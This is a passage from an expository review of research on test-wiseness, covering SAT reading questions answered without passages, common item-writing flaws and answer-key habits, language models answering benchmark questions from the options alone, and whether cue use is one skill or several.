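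Freedle and Kostin, researchers at ETS, which produced the SAT, disputed this. In *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994), they tried to predict how hard each question was from 46 features of the passage and 19 of the question. They assumed that the question features stood for everything other than reading the passage. The passage features explained a good deal of the variation in difficulty, sometimes more than half, and the question features explained little. Freedle and Kostin inferred that Katz and colleagues had exaggerated.

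This only partly answers the original finding. Freedle and Kostin explained why some questions are harder than others, while Katz and colleagues had shown how well people do without reading the passage, and both can be right. A dense passage might make its questions harder for everyone who reads it, even if a shrewd student could answer many of them without it. Freedle and Kostin also used stepwise regression, which builds a prediction by adding or removing features one at a time. With 46 features to choose from instead of 19, this method is more likely to find a good predictor by luck. In their reply, *The SAT Reading Task in Question* (1995), Katz's group stressed the high correlation between people's scores with and without the passages, which an analysis of question difficulty doesn't address.

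In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools questions like those planned for the revised SAT of 1994, but without the passages, and then asked how they had chosen their answers. The students most often reported choosing answers that were consistent with the other questions, or working out the missing passage's theme from all the questions and options together. These strategies were also more likely to succeed than the others they reported.

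According to Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, Powers and Wilson compared 350 high school juniors who answered without the passages with 10,000 students who had taken the test in an earlier trial. The students without passages did worse, but by at most 21 percentage points on any question. That gap seems small for questions that are supposed to depend on a passage, but it probably understates how much the passages help, because Powers and Wilson had chosen verbally able students, who would presumably have outscored the trial group with the passages. Most of the students still recommended reading the passages, although half thought that skipping them might help if time was short.

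Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, found the same kind of reasoning in the pattern of answers. People without the passage guessed a larger share of questions correctly when they saw more questions about it, because they could pool the information. A question's difficulty without the passage also became a better guide to its difficulty with the passage. Freedle and Kostin attributed this to people looking for a theme that makes everything fit together, with or without the passage, and concluded that the reading section was probably valid after all.

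Revising the SAT didn't remove the effect. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* (1999) tested two parallel forms of the new reading section with and without the passages. Scores without the passages were again much better than chance and correlated strongly with verbal SAT scores. The researchers classed more than 60% of the questions as flawed. If they meant that people can answer those questions without the passage, then calling them flawed already assumes one side of the argument.

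### A defective test or a test of verbal reasoning

People who consider the test defective base their argument on the section's name. Anyone who sees a reading comprehension score will assume it shows how well the student understands what they read. That inference is unsafe if a student can earn much of the score without the passage, however clever the student is. The 1965 taxonomy supports this view because it lists using information from other questions as a test-taking strategy. Yang, discussing a later study by Powers and Leung, likewise treats choosing answers for their consistency with other questions as related to Smith's convergence strategy.

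On the other hand, working out the theme of a text from a handful of questions looks a lot like reading. The student has to understand each question, notice what it presupposes, and find an account that fits them all, as a reader does with the sentences of a difficult article. Powers (1995), a reanalysis that found few differences between male and female students in answering without the passage, even describes the task as reasoning in its title, *Performance by Gender on an Unconventional Verbal Reasoning Task*.

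The findings on strategy make it hard to dismiss these students as merely exploiting badly written questions, because they relied mainly on verbal reasoning rather than on tricks that require none, such as picking the longest option. But verbal reasoning is a different skill from reading a passage carefully, and some students may be much better at one than the other. The exam format also makes this kind of reasoning possible, since nobody outside an exam is given several questions and about twenty possible answers on an article they haven't read. As with Messick's example of skill at explaining mathematics, part of the dispute is about what the test should measure, and no experiment can settle that part.

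Evidence could help with other parts of the dispute, but the correlation with verbal SAT scores does not, because both sides expect it. The ability to answer without passages should go with high verbal scores whether it is real verbal ability or a contaminant of the verbal section. Researchers would need an outside measure without answer options, such as the quality of students' summaries of passages they have read. They could then compare students' scores without the passages against those summaries and against a test like Gibb's, which has cues planted in unfamiliar material. A closer match with the summaries would favour verbal reasoning, and a closer match with Gibb's test would favour the defective-test view.

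Examiners could also write passages that contradict what the questions lead students to expect. These would lower the scores of students who rely on guessing the theme, but not those of careful readers. If the same students scored highest on these passages as on ordinary ones, it would be hard to argue that the ordinary questions reward something other than reading. In a training experiment, students could take a short lesson in guessing themes from the questions. If their scores on the reading section rose but their summaries did not improve, the gain would be score inflation.

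The College Board, which owns the SAT, has since created something like a natural experiment by moving American students to a digital exam in 2024. The new exam replaced nine long passages, each with several questions, with 54 short passages that have one question each, so students can no longer pool clues from several questions about the same passage. Patterson, Ulrich and colleagues (2026), in *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?*, studied nearly 90,000 students who took the paper exam in autumn 2023 and the digital one the next spring. Their reading and writing scores on the two exams correlated at 0.87, compared with 0.89 for nearly 100,000 students who, a year earlier, had taken the paper exam twice.

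If pooling clues had strongly affected who scored well, and had little to do with verbal ability, the first correlation should have been noticeably lower than the second. Perhaps few students pooled clues when they had the passage in front of them, or perhaps those who were good at it were also good at the new questions. The comparison can't detect cues inside a single question, which would have the same effect in both formats if they were equally common. Giving students the new questions without their passages would show how many of these cues remain.

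## How far exams share the same flaws, and when a general rule pays

A pupil who learns to pick the longest option on one teacher's exam will gain on another's only if the second teacher also tends to make correct answers long. Researchers have counted exam flaws since at least the 1950s, but most counts show only how often questions are flawed. A flaw can be common and still favor different kinds of answers in different writers' exams.

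Absurd options and options that mean the same thing as each other are wrong whoever wrote them, so if they are common, it is worth looking for them on every exam. Cues from length, position and wording can point toward or away from the right answer, depending on the writer's habits. To show that a rule about length helps, an audit has to report how often the rule would have picked the right answer and compare that with chance.

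### How common flaws are

Yang reviews several audits that found plenty of flaws in professional tests, though testing specialists usually expect these to have fewer flaws than teachers' own tests because publishers spend more time on them. In 1958 Metfessel and Sax examined 19 standardised instruments, including tests of aptitude, achievement and personality. In 29% of the cognitive tests, the correct answer was in the centre position too often. That would be four tests if all 14 non-personality tests counted as cognitive. In the five personality tests, "true" was the scored answer to 60% of the true-or-false items.

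In the 1970s, two national American achievement tests were checked for six kinds of cue. Both had cues in the position and length of the correct answer, though Yang doesn't report whether the correct answers were too long or too short. In the Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills, 20% of the questions could be given away by another question, compared with 6% in the Metropolitan Achievement Test.

Rogers and Bateson found the highest rates in 1991, when they assessed six of the provincial exams that Canadian pupils sat at the end of high school. Between 43% and 80% of the four-option questions were susceptible to test-wiseness, a range that includes Yang's figures for the TOEFL. Pupils' average scores on those questions were 9.2% to 18.4% higher than on the rest. As with the TOEFL, cues may not explain the whole gap.

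University teachers are no better at writing questions without flaws. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* (Rush, Rankin and White, 2016) examined 1,925 questions that 50 teachers at Kansas State University had written for third-year veterinary students. Two of the researchers checked each question for 14 flaws. Only 28.8% of the questions had none, and 37.3% had more than one. Rush and colleagues also cite studies of nursing, accounting and medical exams that found flaws in roughly 46% to 77% of questions.

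Many of these flaws don't help a test-wise student, though. The most common one in the veterinary exams was an awkwardly constructed stem, which affected 29.4% of the multiple-choice questions and probably made them harder. Implausible distractors (22.9%) and grammatical clues (15.4%) are more useful. Students got about 95% of the questions with an implausible distractor right, compared with 80% of those without one.

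Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) give another reason not to equate flaws with cues. In *BenchMarker*, they used language models to check 12 sets of questions against 19 rules for writing questions. AI researchers use most of these sets to compare systems. In seven of the sets, more than 90% of the questions appeared to break at least two rules. Sets drawn from real student exams had far fewer flaws than sets written by crowd workers or machines. Ten AI models averaged 75% on questions that broke two or more rules and 83% on the others. The flawed questions may have been harder for other reasons, but if most of the flaws had been usable cues, the models should have scored higher on those questions.

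### Whether "pick the longest" works everywhere

Rush and colleagues list "longest response is correct" among the most common flaws, at 20.6% of multiple-choice questions. This figure doesn't show that choosing the longest option helps test-takers. Given the mixture of three, four and five options in these exams, the longest would be correct about 23% of the time if length had nothing to do with correctness. The raters may have counted only the conspicuous cases, in which case the longest option is correct more often than 20.6% of the time. Even then, someone would also have to count the conspicuously long distractors to find out whether the rule helps.

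The cue is rare in some places. Sajjad, Iltaf and Khan (2020), in *Nonfunctional distractor analysis*, studied a 181-question exam at a medical college in Rawalpindi, Pakistan. They looked for flaws in the 112 questions that had at least one distractor hardly anybody chose, and found them in 89, about half of the exam. Uneven option length was a flaw in only three. The college checks questions before its more important exams and trains its staff to write them, which may explain the low number.

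*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) allows a direct test of the rule on a much larger set of questions, 11,990 four-option items from the official exam for candidates to Ukraine's appellate courts. The longest option was right 27.8% of the time, against 25% by chance, and the option with the most words was right 30.1% of the time. On average, the correct option was only 2.6 characters longer than a wrong one. An examinee who always picked the longest option would gain about half a mark for every 20 guesses, compared with guessing at random.

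The rule works far better on the 505 questions in *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (Ermilov, 2026). The language model GPT-5.2 wrote these questions from textbooks. In the first version, the correct answer was longer than every other option in over 55% of the questions. All 49 uses of "always" were in wrong options, and all 13 uses of "may" were in correct ones.

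Ermilov then lengthened 136 distractors, which cut the share of questions whose longest option was correct to 43.2%, and argued that picking the longest option would now fail more often than it succeeds. This is true but misleading, because blind guessing fails three times out of four. An examinee who picks the longest option would still expect 3.6 more marks for every 20 guesses than by guessing blindly. Ermilov also replaced "always" with words such as "invariably" and "necessarily", but these too appeared only in wrong options, so an examinee who distrusts all absolute claims would still benefit.

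All 505 questions came from one model, so they are more like the work of one writer than of many, and they don't show that different writers share the flaw. The Ukrainian questions are better evidence on whether writers share it, if several people wrote them, but the effect in those questions is small.

### Position, and true or false

The tendency to put the correct answer in the middle seems to be widely shared, at least when people first write a question. *Guess Where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2001) found that people guessing the answer to a single question favour the middle as strongly as the people who write one. Guessers can therefore benefit from the writers' habit without having learned about it. The paper also found that questions with the correct answer in the middle are easier and distinguish less well between strong and weak students.

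The habit of putting the correct answer in the middle has largely disappeared by the time professional exams reach students, because agencies spread the correct answers evenly across positions. Other exams vary. A systematic review, *Does the Response Options Placement Provide Clues to the Correct Answers* (2022), found that correct answers are often distributed unevenly across positions. The veterinary exams had no such bias, and Rush and colleagues explain that most of the staff knew about the problem and put their options in alphabetical or numerical order. In the Ukrainian exam, the correct answer was A 28.9% of the time, D 21.5%, and B and C 24.8% each, so a student who had learned to guess the middle would gain nothing. Perhaps some of the Ukrainian writers wrote the correct answer first and left it in that position.

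Test makers also habitually balance the answer key, and at least two agencies did so in nearly the same way. Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation, which produces the country's university entrance test, used to follow unwritten rules for each section of 25 four-option questions. Bar-Hillel and Attali report that the correct answer had to appear in each position between four and nine times, and never in the same position more than three times in a row. The SAT papers they studied fit similar rules. Their Underdog strategy, guessing the least-used letter, should therefore have raised scores on both tests, even though the agencies worked in different countries and languages.

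Wrong answers also tend to appear in particular positions. Lions, Monsalve and colleagues (2021), in *The Position of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Test Items*, studied 110 Chilean university entrance tests with 80 questions each. The most tempting wrong answer was most often at C, and wrong answers that almost nobody chose were most often at E, the last position. The pattern was similar across subjects and years, and in a smaller collection of tests from other countries.

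This is good evidence of a shared habit, but it doesn't mean that examinees should avoid E. If the answer key is balanced, E is right as often as any other letter. A usable rule would be that a plausible-looking option at E is more likely than usual to be correct, since distractors there tend to be weak. Nobody seems to have tested whether students notice this.

The Chilean result also suggests another explanation for one of Attali and Bar-Hillel's findings. They reported that about 55% of wrong answers on a typical four-option test are in the two middle positions, and took this as a sign that examinees prefer the middle. Lions and colleagues point out that the strongest distractors may be in those positions.

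True-or-false questions give even less support for a general rule. A student who had noticed the 60% rate that Metfessel and Sax found might always guess "true", but in the veterinary exams 111 statements were true and 126 were false. *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (2026), which examined 539 questions from classroom polls, likewise found that the keys leaned slightly towards false, while students' answers leaned towards true. Some question writers deliberately include more false statements than true ones. Rush and colleagues cite advice to do so because students who guess tend to say "true". A student who always guessed "false" on the veterinary exams would gain about 0.6 of a mark over random guessing for every 20 guesses.

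The option "all of the above" seems to be a more consistent clue from exam to exam. According to William Poundstone's 2014 book *Rock Breaks Scissors*, quoted by Rush and colleagues, it is correct 52% of the time on standardised exams, about twice the chance rate for a question with four options. But even a consistent clue is of little use to students if it is rare, and only 2.4% of the veterinary questions used this option.

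### A shared cue that people can't see

Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, looked for a less obvious cue in how much has been written about each option. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, for example, far more has been written about Paris than about the other two. If correct answers tend to be the options people write about most, an examinee could use this cue without seeing the question. For each question, they retrieved the five Wikipedia passages that best matched all the options together, then counted how many of the five were closest in meaning to each option.

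They tried this on two sets of biopsychology questions by different writers, a set of immunology questions from a pharmacy programme, and SciQ, a public set of school science questions. In all four, the most prevalent option was the right answer more often than chance would predict. The advantage ranged from 0.9 to 9.0 percentage points, and the smallest could easily be luck. A claim about shared flaws needs evidence like this, which shows how often one rule succeeds on questions by several writers.

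People don't seem able to use the cue, however. Zotos and colleagues showed 106 adults the options without the questions and asked which term the most people would recognise. Their choices did not match the terms' prevalence in Wikipedia, and in some sets the adults tended to pick the less prevalent terms. The researchers suggest that writers rarely spell out what everybody already knows. A language model that has read Wikipedia might be better able to exploit the cue.

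The direction of the cue also depended on which model wrote the distractors. When Zotos and colleagues had three AI models from the Qwen family write new distractors for SciQ, the most prevalent option was right 13 to 14 percentage points more often than chance. With distractors by Gemma and GPT-OSS, models from other developers, it was right about 5 points less often than chance. An examinee who learned from Qwen's questions to pick the most prevalent option would therefore do worse than chance on Gemma's.

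The table shows what several fixed rules would earn on 20 four-option questions, compared with the five marks that blind guessing earns on average.

| Rule | Questions | How often it is right | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest option | Ukrainian judges' exam | 27.8% | 0.6 |
| Most words | Ukrainian judges' exam | 30.1% | 1.0 |
| Always A | Ukrainian judges' exam | 28.9% | 0.8 |
| Always B, or always C | Ukrainian judges' exam | 24.8% | 0.0 |
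| Longest option | Petroleum geoscience, after repair | 43.2% | 3.6 |
| Most prevalent in Wikipedia | Biopsychology | 30.9% | 1.2 |
| Most prevalent in Wikipedia | Immunology | 27.4% | 0.5 |
| Most prevalent in Wikipedia | SciQ | 34.0% | 1.8 |

### What AI models find in the options alone

Simple rules may miss cues that a cleverer examinee would find. Researchers can look for such cues by giving a language model the options without the question, as earlier researchers gave students SAT questions without the passage. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model shown only the options scored 34% on SuperGPQA, where chance is 10%, and 51% on MMMU Pro, a set of questions about images with ten options each.

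High scores on many sets suggest that exploitable options are common, but not that one trick works on all of them. The model might be using length in one set and absurd distractors in another, or it might be reasoning. Balepur and colleagues asked models to guess both the missing question and the answer, and counted a success as a shortcut only if the guessed question didn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this requirement cut the share of questions with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. In most of the other cases, the models had worked out roughly what the question was, which resembles what the better students did on the SAT.

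Simple rules explain little of how well models did on the Ukrainian exam without seeing the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38.3% right from the options alone, compared with 30.1% for the best simple rule. Ovcharov removed the questions that Haiku answered correctly in at least five of eight shuffled versions. A stronger model, GPT-5.6, still got 51.5% of the remaining questions right without seeing the question text.

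Ovcharov attributes this to plausibility, meaning that somebody who knows the law can recognise the option that sounds like real law. In one question about what children under 14 may do, the right answer refers to "minor everyday transactions" and a distractor to "various everyday transactions". Only the first is a phrase from the Ukrainian civil code. The rule "choose the option that sounds like the real thing" could work on many professional exams, but only for an examinee who already knows a good deal about the profession.

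The question format matters too. When Ovcharov tried the same procedure on LEXam, a set of law questions with options such as "i and iii", the models did no better than chance. Such options refer to statements in the stem, so an examinee who sees only the options has no content to judge.

### Why independent writers make the same mistakes

Writers who have never met can share a flaw because they face the same difficulties, such as making the key indisputable and finding enough good distractors. Rush and colleagues note that even experienced writers make the key too long, as novices do. Writers are also short of time, since experts estimate that a good multiple-choice question takes 20 to 60 minutes to write, and a teacher with 40 to write will probably not spend that long on each.

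The Chilean pattern may have a similar origin. Lions and colleagues started from the idea that writers think of their best distractors first and write them down in that order. The last position would then tend to get a weak one. This explains the weak distractors at E better than why the strongest are at C rather than at A or B.

Some habits of question writers seem to come from psychology more than from the work itself. For example, writing a question doesn't require putting its answer in the middle. Guessers also look there, so the middle may just seem to most people like a good place to hide something.

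Test writers can also learn the same flaw from a common source. Bar-Hillel and Attali cite a survey of 46 textbooks and other authorities on testing. Of these, 38 discussed balancing the answer key, and 37 recommended it. Neither data nor theory supported the advice, and test writers who followed it made the Underdog strategy possible.

Common sources may matter even more for machine-written exams. Zotos and colleagues found that distractors written by different language models resembled each other more than they resembled human-written ones. The prompt can also add flaws. Ermilov found that the prompt for the petroleum questions required options of equal length, but the correct answer was the longest option in two of its three example questions.

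Causes like these don't affect every exam in the same way, because institutions correct different flaws. The veterinary teachers had dealt with position but not with implausible distractors, and the college in Rawalpindi had nearly eliminated uneven options but not the other flaws. A habit that almost all question writers share may therefore survive in only some finished exams.

### When it pays to study the examiner

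An invented example shows how much depends on whether examiners share a habit. A student sits exams with four options per question and knows nothing about 20 of the questions in each exam. Blind guessing on those 20 earns 5 marks on average.

Suppose first that the longest option is correct 40% of the time in every exam. A student who always chooses it can expect 8 marks, 3 more than from guessing. Knowing who wrote the exam doesn't help, because every examiner has the same habit.

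Suppose the longest option is correct 40% of the time in half the exams and 10% of the time in the rest. The student who always chooses it would average 8 marks per exam in the first group and 2 in the second. The overall average is 5, the same as for blind guessing.

A student who knows each examiner's habit also picks the longest option in the first half and gets 8 marks. In the second half, he or she avoids the longest option and guesses among the other three. The correct answer is one of those three 90% of the time, so each guess has a 30% chance of being right, and the student expects 6 marks. The average is 7, a gain of 2.

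| | Longest is right 40% of the time in every exam | 40% in half the exams, 10% in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 5 | 5 |
| Always choosing the longest | 8 | 5 |
| Knowing each examiner's habit | 8 | 7 |

The same calculation works for other mixtures. If *p* is the proportion of exams in which the longest option is right 40% of the time, and it is right 10% of the time in the rest, then:

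- always choosing the longest gains 6*p* − 3 marks
- knowing each examiner's habit gains 2*p* + 1 marks

When three quarters of the exams share the habit, the fixed rule gains 1.5 marks and knowledge of the examiner gains 2.5. When fewer than half share it, the fixed rule loses marks. Knowledge of the examiner still gains some, because a test-taker can also use an examiner's habit of avoiding long keys.

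The example's first assumption is that the second group of examiners almost never makes the longest option correct. Suppose instead that they make the shortest option correct 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. Always choosing the longest option then earns 4 marks in their exams instead of 2, and the average gain across all the exams is 1 mark. Opposite habits cancel only if the losses are as large as the gains. A student who knows each examiner's habit would gain 3 marks in every exam.

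The example also assumes that the student knows nothing about the 20 questions. A student who can rule out two distractors on each, regardless of their length, expects 10 marks from guessing between the other two options. If the longest option is right 40% of the time, choosing it whenever it hasn't been ruled out raises this to 12. The cue adds 2 marks instead of 3 because the student has already ruled out some of the wrong options it would help avoid.

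Formula scoring doesn't remove the advantage. With four options, the usual deduction is a third of a mark for each wrong answer. Where the longest-option rule works 40% of the time, a student who follows it gets 8 right and 12 wrong, for 4 marks, while the blind guesser averages zero. The deduction makes all the gains in the example a third larger.

The cue might also be stronger or weaker on the questions a student is unsure of than on the rest. Question writers may qualify complicated answers the most, which would help the student, or most of the long correct answers may be on easy questions the student can already answer.

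The 40% rate is an assumption. It is close to the rate for the repaired petroleum questions but far above the rate for the Ukrainian exam, so 3 marks is probably more than most students could gain from answer length on a carefully written exam.

Finally, the student has to find out each examiner's habit. In the mixed case, the student can do no better than blind guessing without knowing which kind of examiner wrote the paper. Old papers with answers can help. Suppose the student looks at five old questions and concludes that the examiner favours long correct answers if the longest option was right in at least two. The student will judge the examiner correctly about 79% of the time and gain about 1.2 marks on average, after allowing for mistakes. With 20 old questions and a threshold of at least five, the student will be correct about 95% of the time and gain about 1.8 marks, close to the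 maximum of 2.

The student may not need old papers. If the student knows the answers to another 20 questions on the exam, those can serve as the sample, provided the examiner's habit is the same throughout. Like the Underdog strategy, this requires some knowledge of the subject.

Other examiners are harder to study. A teacher who keeps the question papers and returns only a total score reveals very little, and if an examiner's habits change every year, old papers are misleading. Keeping a habit secret gives little protection if the papers are public, as Bar-Hillel and Attali showed with the SAT.

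## Whether test-wiseness is one skill or several

A student who has learned to pick the longest option may or may not also notice an absurd distractor or a grammatical mismatch. If these are all one skill, a test-wise student should gain marks on any flawed exam. If they are separate tricks, the student should gain marks only on exams with the flaws they know about.

### What each view predicts

Thorndike thought of test-wiseness as a lasting trait. On that view, people who use one cue well should also use the others well, in history as much as in biology. The most test-wise pupils one year should still be among the most test-wise a few years later.

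The rival view is that test-wiseness is a collection of separate tricks, so skill with one cue is a poor guide to skill with another. This view also fits the same results across subjects and over time. A pupil who distrusts the word "always" in a history test can distrust it in biology too, and will probably still distrust it two years later, even if they never notice that correct answers tend to be long. Deciding between the two views requires measuring how strongly people's use of one cue correlates with their use of others.

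Even a strong correlation between scores on different cues would need careful interpretation, because verbal ability could produce it. Yang cites three studies that found high correlations between verbal ability and test-wiseness, though in a fourth, of 76 inner-city children, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.46. Suppose verbal ability correlates at 0.5 with the use of each of two cues. Scores on the two cues would then correlate at 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), even if they had nothing else in common.

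### Gibb's test and its trained students

Researchers measure test-wiseness on its own by writing questions that nobody could answer from knowledge and planting cues in them. For example, a question might be about why the Treaty of Vessmark collapsed, and only one of its answer options might fit the grammar of the stem. The treaty is fictional, so a student who answers correctly either used the cue or guessed.

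Gibb's 1964 test was the first thorough test of test-wiseness. It has 70 questions that look like hard history questions, ten for each of seven cues that can help a test-taker guess the answer: absurd options, absolute words, grammatical mismatches, words shared by the question and the correct answer, unusually long correct answers, unusually precise correct answers, and questions that give away the answer to another.

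Gibb taught 101 college students to spot the cues and left another 92 untrained. The trained students scored significantly higher, as expected if the test measures the use of cues. According to Nguyen, the untrained students averaged 29.67 out of 70, and a later group of 173 untrained students averaged 24.08. If each question had four options, blind guessing would average 17.5 points, so students seem to pick up some cues without training.

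Reliability measures the consistency of a set of test scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from luck, and it runs from 0 to 1. Researchers often estimate it from how strongly scores on a test's questions correlate with one another. For Gibb's test, reliability was 0.72 in the untrained group and 0.90 in the trained group.

A reliability of 0.90 is weak evidence that test-wiseness is a single skill. Gibb taught the cues together, so students who paid attention would have improved on every cue more than students who didn't, and that alone would make scores on different cues correlate. Long tests also tend to be reliable whatever they measure. By the standard formula for test length, a 70-question test reaches a reliability of 0.72 when the average correlation between two questions is only about 0.035, and 0.90 when it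 is about 0.11. Several loosely related skills could easily produce correlations that small.

### From one school subject to another

In 1966 Millman gave high school and college students four tests, each with equal numbers of questions from English literature, mathematics, history, political science and biology. One test covered the habits of question writers, such as making the correct answer longer. The others covered resemblances between the question and the correct answer, knowing when a guess is worthwhile, and deduction from the options. Millman separated what the tests measured from how they measured it in the analysis, and found that the academic subject made little difference.

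This supports the idea that cue use is general across subjects, but less strongly than it seems to, because Millman chose content that nobody could know. That removed most of the partial knowledge students bring to a real exam, which varies by subject. The result suggests that the tricks aren't specific to a subject, but it doesn't show that the same pupils would benefit most from flawed exams in every subject.

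The tests were also unreliable. Their average reliability was 0.53 for the high school students and 0.38 for the college students, and that much luck in the scores can easily hide a real difference between subjects. Some of the figures for the college students were zero, which Yang suggests may be because test-wiseness isn't a single thing. But these figures appear to be reliabilities, and a reliability of zero means that part of the test measured nothing consistently, so it doesn't help show how many skills there are.

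### From one school year to another

Hampton, Koehler and Slakter (1970), in *Grade Level, Sex, and Selected Aspects of Test-Wiseness*, tested American pupils in grades 5 to 11 (about ages 10 to 17) on four cues: absurd options, options with the same meaning, absolute words, and words shared by the stem and the correct answer. Yang puts the sample at 1,070 pupils, with another 1,291 in a replication. Scores rose with grade, and boys and girls did equally well.

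Older pupils might differ from younger ones for reasons other than age, so it helps to follow the same children over time. In *Longitudinal Studies of Test-Wiseness* (1974), Crehan, Slakter and Koehler tested 539 pupils twice, two years apart. Scores rose significantly in four of five cases, and the researchers concluded that test-wiseness is a stable characteristic. Both can be true because pupils can all improve while keeping roughly the same order. A further study by Crehan and three others in 1978 found that test-wiseness rose over eight years and that large individual differences remained in high school.

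Neither result favours one skill over several. Older pupils have sat more exams, but they also read better and know more, and all three would raise their scores on most cues. A stable total score could come from one lasting skill or from several that pupils learned at different times.

### From one cue to another

In 1972, Diamond and Evans tested whether pupils who did well with one kind of cue also did well with others. They gave 95 sixth-grade pupils questions with five kinds of cue: correct answers longer than the other options, words shared by the question and the correct answer, absolute words, grammatical mismatches, and options with the same meaning. Correlations between the pupils' scores on different cues ranged from 0.02 to 0.33. Intelligence scores were moderately related to scores on three of the cues, but unrelated to scores on long correct answers and options with the same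 meaning. Diamond and Evans concluded that test-wiseness is specific to particular cues.

The conclusion may be right, but a single skill would also produce low correlations if the subtests were unreliable enough, and subtests of this kind usually are. Yang gives median reliabilities for the main sample of Hampton and colleagues of 0.46 for options with the same meaning, 0.31 for words shared by the stem and the key, 0.25 for absurd options and only 0.08 for absolute words. The test had 16 questions on cues, an average of four per cue.

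Reliability is low partly because there are few questions, and partly because many cues only improve the odds of guessing correctly. In a hypothetical subtest of four questions with four options each, half the pupils know the trick and use it every time, while the rest guess blindly. If the cue is a grammatical mismatch that reveals the answer, the first half gets all four right and the second half averages one. The reliability is then about 0.86. If the cue is one absurd option, the pupils who know the trick still have to guess among the other three, and they average 1.33 right answers instead of 1. The reliability falls to about 0.03, even though just as many pupils have the skill.

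Real subtests show a similar pattern. Allan's students in Hong Kong were much more consistent on items with grammatical cues than on items where options had the same meaning, although Allan attributed this to their level of English. Rogers and Bateson tested 936 pupils on four cues, most of which only eliminate options, and found subtest reliabilities of 0.16 to 0.36.

### Correcting for unreliability

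Luck adds variation to the scores on each subtest. If the luck on one is unrelated to the luck on the other, it adds nothing to what the two have in common, so it makes the correlation smaller than it would be between perfect measures. The usual correction undoes this:

correlation between the skills = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of first subtest × reliability of second subtest)

Suppose that scores for absurd options and for options with the same meaning correlate at 0.20, an invented but typical figure, and that the subtests have the reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.46 from 1970. Then:

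0.20 ÷ √(0.25 × 0.46) = 0.20 ÷ 0.34 = 0.59

A fairly close relationship may therefore produce a correlation that looks negligible. Two such subtests could correlate at only about 0.34 even if they measured exactly the same skill. The highest correlation that Diamond and Evans found was about the same.

Researchers can't simply use the reliabilities from Hampton's pupils to correct results from another sample, let alone another test, and conclude that test-wiseness is one skill. Reliability is a property of a set of scores, not of the test, as NCME (2025), the American association of specialists in educational measurement, explains in its teaching material. The same questions can be more reliable in a mixed group than in one where everybody is about equally test-wise.

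The correction also magnifies chance errors. With 95 pupils, an observed correlation of 0.20 has a confidence interval from about 0 to 0.39. Dividing by 0.34 widens the interval to between about 0 and above 1, so the data would fit unrelated skills, identical skills, or anything in between.

Chance errors on the two subtests may not be independent either. A pupil who is tired or misreads the instructions scores lower on both, which makes the corrected figure too high. Dependable answers need longer subtests. A four-question subtest with a reliability of 0.25 would need 48 questions to reach 0.80, according to the formula for test length.

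### A better test for medical students

Even a short test can avoid low reliability. Harvill (1985), in *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students*, produced two versions of a 24-question test with medical content. Each version has four questions for every one of six cues, including correct answers that are longer than the other options, options with the same meaning, and Smith's convergence.

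| Test | Questions on cues | People tested | Reliability of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hampton and colleagues | 16 | 1,070 pupils | 0.44 |
| Rogers and Bateson | 24 | 936 pupils | 0.37 |
| Harvill, one version | 24 | 39 medical students | 0.65 |
| Harvill, both versions | 48 | 39 medical students | 0.79 |
| Gibb | 70 | 92 untrained students | 0.72 |

The sample was small, at 39 students, and Harvill had doubts about keeping the convergence questions. But scores on the test rose after nursing and medical students took lessons in test-taking. The scores also correlated with course grades, which Harvill counts as evidence that the test is valid. The correlation could equally mean that students who knew more medicine found the cues easier to use.

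The two versions correlated at 0.68, and each had a reliability of 0.65. Correcting for unreliability gives 0.68 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.05, which is impossible for a real correlation. With so few students, this could be chance. But a mixture of skills could also produce this result, because reliability estimates based on agreement between questions tend to be too low when a test mixes several skills. Harvill shows that a short test can rank people fairly consistently on cues in general, but not whether the people who are best at using one cue are also best at using the others.

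### How many factors

Factor analysis uses the correlations among many scores to estimate how few underlying abilities, or factors, could explain them. In 1990 Miller, Fuqua and Fagley applied it to 181 undergraduates' scores on the seven parts of Gibb's test and found two factors. The first, "overt cues", covered correct answers that are longer or more precise than the other options, grammatical mismatches, and words shared by the question and the correct answer. The second, "subtle cues", covered absurd options, absolute words, and questions that give away the answers to others.

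This is weaker evidence against a single skill than it sounds, because the method required the factors to be uncorrelated and so could not have found two closely related ones. Harmon, Morse and Morse removed that restriction in a 1994 study of 173 undergraduates. A one-factor model fitted their data, and so did a model with two factors correlated at 0.72. When they reanalysed the 1990 data, the model with two correlated factors fitted and the one-factor model did not.

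A correlation of 0.72 means that the two factors share about half their variation (0.72² = 0.52). It is better compared with a corrected figure like the 0.59 above than with the 0.02 to 0.33 that Diamond and Evans reported, because factor analysis sets aside the luck in each subtest. Verbal ability would have to correlate at about 0.85 with both factors to produce 0.72 by itself, which seems too high.

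The 0.72 leaves out some of the evidence for separate tricks, though. Factor analysis sets aside anything peculiar to one cue. Two of Gibb's seven cues, absolute words and words shared by the stem and the key, also dropped out of both of Harmon's factors, perhaps because the students scored close to chance on them. The figure therefore describes only how the other five are related. Students who were good at those five may have missed the other two completely.

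Yang, drawing on earlier work with Rogers, suggests that the factors separate cues that need no knowledge of the subject from cues that need a little. This explains most of the results, since students need no knowledge of history to see that an option is too long, but they need some to see that it is absurd. If so, there may be a single skill at noticing cues, and knowledge of history may affect how much it helps on some questions. But absolute words don't fit this explanation, because Miller and colleagues found them among the subtle cues even though they need no knowledge of history.

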